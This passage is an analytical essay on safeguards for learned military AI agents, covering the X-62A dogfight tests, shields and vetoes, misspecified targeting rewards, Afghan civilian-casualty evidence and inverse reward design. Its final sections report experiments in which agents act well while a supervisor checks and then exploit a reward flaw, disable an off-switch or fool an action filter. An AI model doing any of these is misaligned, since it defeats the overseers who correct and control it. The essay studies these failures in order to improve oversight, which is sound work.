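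The test team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, two aircraft on a collision course would go from 2,000 feet apart to the 500-foot minimum in less than a second. A safety pilot would have to disengage the agent well before it broke the rule, for the same reason that a shield has to block some weapons before release.

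### What a record without violations is worth

DARPA said the agents did not violate the training rules during the test campaign, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Together, these reports suggest that the agents followed the rules themselves, which a clean record with frequent overrides would not show.

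The sample is small, however. The campaign had 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One (2024). If one unchanged agent had flown all of them under similar conditions, a record of no violations would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 13\%$$

of flights.

The agent also kept changing. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Johns Hopkins APL coordinated changes to the agents, the control laws and the onboard software for each flight test. Engineers could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off, and pilots switched between agents in the air to compare them. The flight record therefore covers a series of agents, and the latest may have flown only a few times.

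Pope and colleagues found that the same network produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one millionth, but at 50 decisions a second they were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team truncated the decimals of the inputs and outputs to make the results match. Engineers who test a policy on one processor and fly it on another would need to check for such differences.

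A synthesised shield would make frequent updates to the agent easier to justify, because its guarantee holds for any agent as long as the aircraft behaves as the shield's model assumes. If the agent instead learns the rules in training, each new agent needs new evidence that it follows them.

Nobody outside the programme can tell how much the training rules reduced the agents' fighting performance, because officials classified the results of the dogfights. ACE's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the tests were meant to show that such agents could fly safely in air combat. The U.S. Air Force (2022) replaced the 2020 rules days before the first X-62A flights but kept their limit on head-on gun attacks, so an agent that followed the new rules would have had to give up the tactic that won in 2020.

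### Later aircraft and the decision to fire

Two US programmes build on ACE. One, AI Reinforcements (AIR), is to study combat between several aircraft whose agents have incomplete and uncertain information, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper. The other, VENOM, converts standard F-16s into test aircraft by automating the flight controls and sensors, but leaves the core software unchanged. In 2026 DARPA announced flights in which AI controlled one of these jets.

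The German company Helsing tested its Centaur agent on a Saab Gripen E in 2025, in combat exercises beyond visual range. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, and the pilot decided whether to do so. The pilot's decision also works as a deployment-only veto, because the pilot can decline a shot that the agent proposes. The pilot may have little independent information on a target too far away to see, so the veto's reliability depends on the quality of the sensor data on the display.

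The X-62A tests hardly raised the question of who authorises a weapon release. The early sorties used simulated weapons, and Kohler mentions no live ones in the later dogfights. Public information about VENOM covers flight controls and sensors but doesn't establish who would approve a shot.

| Safeguard | How it worked | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude floor in Lockheed Martin's agent | Fixed penalty in the reward | Training constraint |
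| Distance in head-on attacks, AlphaDogfight | No penalty in Lockheed Martin's reward | None |
| Flight limits, collision avoidance and training rules on the X-62A | Part of training, by an undisclosed method | Training constraint |
| Safety pilots on the X-62A | Could disengage the agent | Deployment-only veto |
| Pilot's decision to fire on the Gripen E | Could decline a proposed shot | Deployment-only veto |

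F-16s flown by people do have a shield, a collision avoidance system. It takes control when a crash is imminent and the pilot is not reacting, and it has saved a number of lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A flights, said ACE built on this system, among other efforts.

A safeguard like the safety pilot will matter more when no pilot is on board. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the ACE tests inform their development. A remote operator would have to rely on a radio link that an enemy may jam, and could easily be too slow in a close dogfight. An automatic shield could take over the safety pilot's role for collisions and altitude, where engineers can state the rules in numbers.

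### Measured distances and labelled targets

All the rules that officials reported for the X-62A, including those the Defense Department called ethical, concern flight limits, positions and lines of fire. Engineers can allow for errors in measuring these with a margin, like the one below the harm cap. If the error in the measured distance has a standard deviation of 20 feet, requiring a measured distance of at least 547 feet keeps the chance that the true distance is under 500 feet to less than 1% at any given check.

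A distance margin does not help an agent identify aircraft. An agent that mistakes an airliner for a hostile aircraft at 5,000 feet will make the same mistake at 500 feet, unless the shorter distance gives it a better image.

Even a rule about lines of fire depends partly on detecting every aircraft that might be in the way. On a test range, controllers know which aircraft are present. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

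It is also much easier to count violations of a distance rule than violations of the duty of distinction. Recorded positions show how close the two aircraft came. To identify a violation of distinction, investigators have to establish what the target really was, which may be impossible after a strike.

The Air Force's training rules for ground attack come closer to this problem. They require crews to have at least three independent checks that the targeting is correct before releasing a weapon that flies to coordinates. These checks can catch a mistyped coordinate or a faulty navigation system. They don't establish that the building at those coordinates is a lawful target, so an agent could pass all three and still strike a hospital.

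The X-62A flights are evidence that learned policies can follow numerical rules during fast manoeuvres against a human opponent, at least over a few supervised flights. But the only target was an F-16 that everyone had agreed to treat as the enemy, so the dogfights could not test whether the agents would recognise a civilian aircraft and hold fire.

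## When the mission objective itself is wrong

In the dogfights, nobody disputed that hitting the other aircraft was the right goal. A government at war usually wants something less direct, such as a settlement it can accept, and destroying lawful targets doesn't always bring that closer. If the reward counts only destroyed targets, an agent can obey every rule and still leave the government worse off. Such a reward is a *misspecified objective*, one that ranks outcomes differently than the commander or government would.

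### What the missile agent earns points for

At the end of each simulated strike, the hypersonic missile agent built by Gaudet and colleagues receives the reward

$$r = 10\sum_i d_i V_i$$

where V_i is the true value of target i, and d_i is 1 if the missiles destroyed it and 0 if they didn't. The simulator draws the values at random. They start at 1 and reach a maximum of between 10 and 15, with low values more common than high ones. In a real system, somebody would have to decide what makes one target worth 10 and another worth 1.

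The formula has no term for dead civilians or for the enemy's response. Its score also can't go below zero, which is the score when the defences intercept every missile. Training therefore can't represent a strike that leaves the government worse off than no strike. The agent can't decline to attack either, because it has to assign every missile to a target.

These choices suit the paper's purpose of comparing the agent with a conventional solver that maximises the same total, but they would be a problem in a fielded weapon. For example, a government might want to spare a headquarters whose commander it needs for ceasefire talks, but the agent would favour it as a target if its value were high. Escalation is another omission. The paper suggests launching several missiles from one rocket, as the United States does with its nuclear weapons, and an adversary who detects the launch may not know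 that the warheads are conventional.

Checking the results afterwards might not expose a mistaken objective. Gaudet and colleagues suggest that when missiles attack in waves, the last wave could assess how effective the earlier ones were and report back. If that report counts destroyed targets, as the reward does, it could record a politically disastrous attack as a success.

### Lawful strikes and lost support in Afghanistan

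On 4 May 2009, US aircraft bombed Taliban fighters during a battle near the village of Gerani in Farah province. *Farah Report Recommends Steps to Avoid Civilian Casualties* (Garamone, 2009) reported that the bombing killed 78 fighters and at least 26 civilians, and that military investigators judged it to be within the rules of armed conflict. The military was investigating itself, since the commander of U.S. Central Command ordered the inquiry and approved its findings (U.S. Central Command, 2009).

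The investigators nevertheless recommended different tactics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they wanted commanders to treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success" when troops faced no direct or imminent threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghan procedure faulted* reported that a second round of strikes, which a B-1B bomber carried out after sunset, had followed the laws of war but not the commanders' own directives. A reward based only on the number of fighters killed would have given the battle a high score.

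On 2 July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF), issued a new tactical directive. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, quotes its warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by alienating the population. The directive restated popular support as "the ultimate objective of every action we take". It also restricted the means by allowing troops to bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in one, a unit could break contact and wait them out. Commanders could still protect troops in direct combat.

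A later version under General David Petraeus, which U.S. Central Command published in part, required the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present. If the commander could not determine this, the directive prohibited the strike except under two conditions related to the risk to ISAF and Afghan forces.

The directives show what the generals believed about civilian casualties. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested those beliefs by combining ISAF's records of violent incidents with its records of civilian casualties from January 2009 to March 2010. The casualty records covered 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents. Insurgents caused most of these casualties.

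Heavy fighting leads both to casualties and to more fighting, so a simple comparison of districts with and without casualties would be misleading. Condra and colleagues therefore matched districts with similar past trends in violence. They estimated that a typical ISAF-caused incident with two civilian casualties led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

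They also tried to establish why. If people attack ISAF to avenge relatives or neighbours, violence should rise for a long time but only locally. If casualties help insurgents recruit through general anger, violence should also rise in other districts. If people stop giving ISAF information, violence should rise quickly but briefly. And if ISAF risks civilian lives mainly to hit valuable targets, violence should fall temporarily because the insurgents have lost people they need. The data showed a lasting local rise, which fits revenge best. There was no short-run effect in either direction, and so no sign that the military value of the targets made up for the casualties.

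The estimate has several weaknesses. Matching only removes differences that show up in past violence, so a planned offensive could have caused both the casualties and the later attacks. Both sets of records come mainly from ISAF itself, although staff checked the casualty data against media reports. The casualty records list who was responsible, the weapon and the victims, but not whether the incident was lawful. The figure of six is therefore not specific to lawful strikes, although a finding of lawfulness would probably do little to console a bereaved family.

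The result also did not carry over to Iraq, where Condra and colleagues found no long-run effect. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used declassified data to show a different harm there: Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces inadvertently killed civilians. A designer who set the penalty for a civilian death using evidence from one of these wars could not assume it was right for the other.

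Such a deduction is harder to learn from experience because the missile agent's episode ends within seconds, while the effect in Afghanistan built up over six weeks. Even if the episode lasted six weeks, that would be about 3.6 million steps at one decision per second, and a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce a loss that far ahead to practically nothing. The designers would have to estimate the later loss themselves and subtract it at the moment of the strike.

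### A limit does not change the ranking

Suppose every strike in the four-option example damages the government's cause, and more harmful strikes damage it more. Each option then has a *true worth* as well as a reward, measured on the same scale.

| Option | Reward | Estimated harm | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Strike B | 8 | 4.9 | −6 |
| Strike C | 7 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

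The reward ranks the options in exactly the opposite order to their true worth. With a shield in the loop, training leads to

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in P} r(a)$$

where P is the set of permitted actions and r is the reward. The government gets the true worth of a*, but true worth appears nowhere in the formula. The shield only determines P. For any two strikes in P, the agent still prefers the one with the higher reward, so it launches B every time, for a true worth of −6.

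Constrained training works slightly differently, because the budget acts like a penalty on the constrained cost. The penalty can change how the agent ranks two strikes, but only according to how much of that cost each strike causes.

| Mechanism | What the agent does | Average reward | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | A | 10 | −8 |
| Shield in the loop | B | 8 | −6 |
| Forbidden strikes in at most 5% of episodes | 5% A, 95% B | 8.1 | −6.1 |
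| Average harm of at most 2 | 27% A, 73% C | 7.8 | −3.6 |
| Deployment-only veto, fallback of holding fire | Holds fire | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment-only veto, fallback to the next choice | B | 8 | −6 |

Training behind the shield makes the outcome worse here. If an untrained policy chose at random and the shield held fire whenever the policy proposed A, the average true worth would be (0 − 6 − 2 + 0) / 4 = −2. Training lowers this to −6 because the agent gets better at pursuing a bad goal.

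The veto gets the best result only because it falls back to holding fire, which happens to be the best option. If it falls back to the policy's next choice, it does as badly as the shield. Holding fire can also be the wrong choice, for example when the agent is defending a convoy. If holding fire then has a true worth of −10, the veto that holds fire gives −10, while the shield in the loop still gives −6.

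### When constraints limit the damage

A wrong objective may matter less if constraints rule out its worst results, as they can in the example. An average-harm budget of 5 gives a true worth of −6.9, a budget of 2 gives −3.6, 0.5 gives −2, and a budget of zero makes the agent hold fire. Each reduction helps because the more harmful strikes also do more political damage.

The Afghan directives relied on the same connection. Generals who believed that civilian casualties lost them public support could protect that support by restricting the strikes most likely to kill civilians. A shield that enforced the restriction on bombing compounds would have protected part of the political objective, even if the agent was rewarded for the number of fighters it killed.

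The reply fails when the damage comes from something nobody constrained. Suppose the agent can also launch strike D on an early-warning radar in an empty desert, with a reward of 9 and an estimated harm of zero. Destroying the radar would make a nuclear-armed enemy fear a surprise attack, so the strike's true worth is −50. The cap of 5 permits D, and an agent trained behind the shield launches it every time. Without the shield, the agent would launch A, which has a true worth of −8.

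Tightening the harm budget now lowers the true worth of the best policy. With a budget of 2, the best policy launches A a third of the time and D otherwise, for a true worth of −36. With a budget of zero, it always launches D, for a true worth of −50. A rule written for one purpose can therefore push the agent towards damage of another kind. This is not a reason to permit strike A, which the law forbids whatever the political result.

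The designers can put the radar on the no-strike list, and the shielded agent then goes back to launching B, but somebody has to think of the radar first. Officials said that McChrystal's directive was general because nobody could foresee every eventuality, and he expected commanders to understand its intent and apply it themselves. An officer who had read it could recognise a strike that would turn a valley's people against the coalition even if the directive didn't list it, whereas a shield enforces only the conditions that engineers wrote into it.

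An enemy can also exploit a wrong reward. Condra and colleagues quote Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, who said that the Taliban used civilians as barriers and that the United States would "play right into their hands" by attacking anyway. An enemy that benefits politically from being bombed could place valuable equipment where a strike would be permitted but unpopular. A reward based only on destroyed equipment would not discourage an agent from striking it.

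### Treating the reward as evidence

Correcting the objective requires information that the written reward doesn't contain. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one method, *inverse reward design*, in 2017. It treats the reward as evidence of what its designers wanted rather than a complete statement of their goals.

The method assumes that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, and that it produces good behaviour in those situations. If R is the true objective, r the written reward and M the situations the designers considered, the probability that they would write r is modelled as

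$$P(r \mid R, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{behaviour that } r \text{ produces in } M)\right]\big)$$

where β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

$$P(R \mid r, M) \propto P(r \mid R, M)\,P(R)$$

In the original demonstration, a simulated robot planned routes across maps that contained lava. The designers had not anticipated lava, so their reward gave the robot no reason to avoid it. A planner that followed the reward literally often crossed the lava, while a cautious planner using inverse reward design mostly went around it.

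Suppose the targeting agent's designers wrote its reward for a test range with no civilians nearby. There, the written reward and the true worth would give every strike the same score, so the designers' choice of reward is no evidence for one over the other. An agent that starts out considering the two equally likely therefore continues to do so. In a populated area, where the two differ, the average of the two scores is 1 for strike A, 1 for B, 2.5 for C and 0 for holding fire. An agent that maximises the average launches C, whose true worth is −2, while an agent that judges each option by its worse score holds fire.

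More generally, let q be the probability that the true-worth column is the right one. With the shield blocking A, the average scores are

$$B: 8 - 14q \qquad C: 7 - 9q \qquad \text{hold fire}: 0$$

so an agent that maximises the average launches B if q is below 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and about 0.78, and otherwise holds fire. The result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly.

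Judging each option by its worse score avoids choosing q, but it can make the agent useless, because the agent never fires if it considers even one objective under which every strike is harmful. If the designers instead leave out the possibility that strikes alienate the population, the agent assigns it no probability and behaves as if the written reward were correct.

The calculation is also hard for a large problem. To find the probability that the designers would write one reward, the agent has to compare it with others they could have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. You can do this by hand with four options, but a campaign would need approximations, and their errors could affect which strikes the agent chooses.

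### Asking a person

An agent that is uncertain about the objective can also ask someone. Let U be the true worth of a strike, which the agent doesn't know. If it strikes without asking, it expects E[U]. If it asks a reviewer who knows U and approves only beneficial strikes, it expects

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(U, 0)\right] \ge \max\left(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right)$$

so, provided that asking costs nothing, it never loses by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this reasoning in 2017 to show why an uncertain agent can have an incentive to let people switch it off. An agent that is certain of its objective gains nothing from being switched off, and will resist if resisting earns more reward.

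In the example with q at 0.5, strike C is worth either 7 or −2, so asking the reviewer raises its expected value from 2.5 to 3.5. Asking raises strike B's expected value from 1 to 4, because the reviewer would block it whenever it would do damage. An uncertain agent with a perfect reviewer therefore proposes B instead of C, which is riskier if the reviewer is imperfect. If reviewers always approve beneficial strikes but also wrongly approve a fraction e of damaging ones, B is worth 4 − 3e and C is worth 3.5 − e. C becomes the better proposal only when e is above 25%.

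Reviewing each strike takes time that the missile agent doesn't have, and a reviewer would need to understand the political situation as well as the sensor image. People could review the goals instead, before training or launch. Showing officials a reward formula is unlikely to be enough, because its consequences are hard to foresee. Engineers could show them what the trained agent does in simulated campaigns, or ask them to compare outcomes in pairs. In the example, a single comparison between launching B and holding fire would expose the error. But 100 possible outcomes make 4,950 pairs, so officials could judge only a sample.

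Their judgement may also be wrong. McChrystal issued his directive a year before Condra and colleagues published their estimate, so he had to rely on experience and on incidents like the one at Farah. If officials had believed that strikes weakened the insurgency with little political damage, they would have approved the wrong reward when they reviewed it.

Objectives also change during a war. The 2009 directive required every commander in Afghanistan to put popular support first, but an order alone could not have given a learned policy that objective. Unless the policy already took a suitable description of the objective as an input, engineers would have had to rewrite the reward, then retrain and retest the agent. They could have updated a veto much sooner, but that would only have changed which strikes were permitted.

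### What overrides can reveal about the reward

A log of overrides, like the reports Arkin's governor sent to operators, can help reviewers find a wrong reward. If a veto applied only at deployment blocks the same strike in every episode, the reward evidently favours something the rule forbids.

Langlois and Everitt showed that some learning algorithms remove this signal while still exploiting the flaw. In one of their experiments, an agent chose between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation. In either place it could complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. Completing the task earned 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent lost 3 points. To make the agent explore both places, the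 environment reversed the agent's choice 10% of the time.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

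The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% reversals. Completing the task honestly in both places would have averaged 1.8. No algorithm's learned policy varied across the 100 training runs. The evolution strategy scored highest because its agent behaved well while the supervisor was checking and exploited the flaw afterwards. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa scored lowest, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their aborted attempts "make the reward misspecification obvious to the overseer".

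In another test, an agent on a grid could press a button to disable its off-switch before a supervisor interrupted it. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with the other two algorithms learned to disable it. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier project in which an agent found inputs that fooled a learned action filter. When this happens, the filter stops overriding the agent, but the forbidden behaviour continues.

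A well-known story from 2023 describes a military version of this. In *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater reported a US Air Force colonel's account of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator for refusing permission to strike. The colonel later said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how a real system behaves. A drone could behave this way only if its algorithm adapted to overrides, its reward ignored the operator's life, and no shield blocked attacks on friendly forces.

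Even without any such deception, training with a shield in the loop can remove the warning that overrides provide. If each override carries a penalty, the agent learns to propose B, and the log is empty in deployment. The reward is still wrong, and the agent's true worth is −6, compared with 0 for the agent with a veto, whose log is full of overrides. An engineer who compared only the logs would prefer the agent that does more damage. I infer this from how the algorithms work; nobody appears to have tested it on a targeting agent.

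Designers can recover part of the signal by keeping the override log from early in training, when the policy still proposes A about a quarter of the time. They can also train a second copy in simulation without the shield and see which actions it chooses. In constrained training, the final penalty shows how strongly the reward favors breaking the limit. Frequent overrides don't always mean the reward is wrong, though, because the shield may be overcautious.

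These checks can only detect a conflict between the reward and the rule. If strike A had never been available, even an agent without a shield would launch B, so there would be no overrides, and the true worth would still be −6. Someone would have to examine what happened after the permitted strikes to discover that, as Condra and colleagues did when they compared later violence across Afghan districts.
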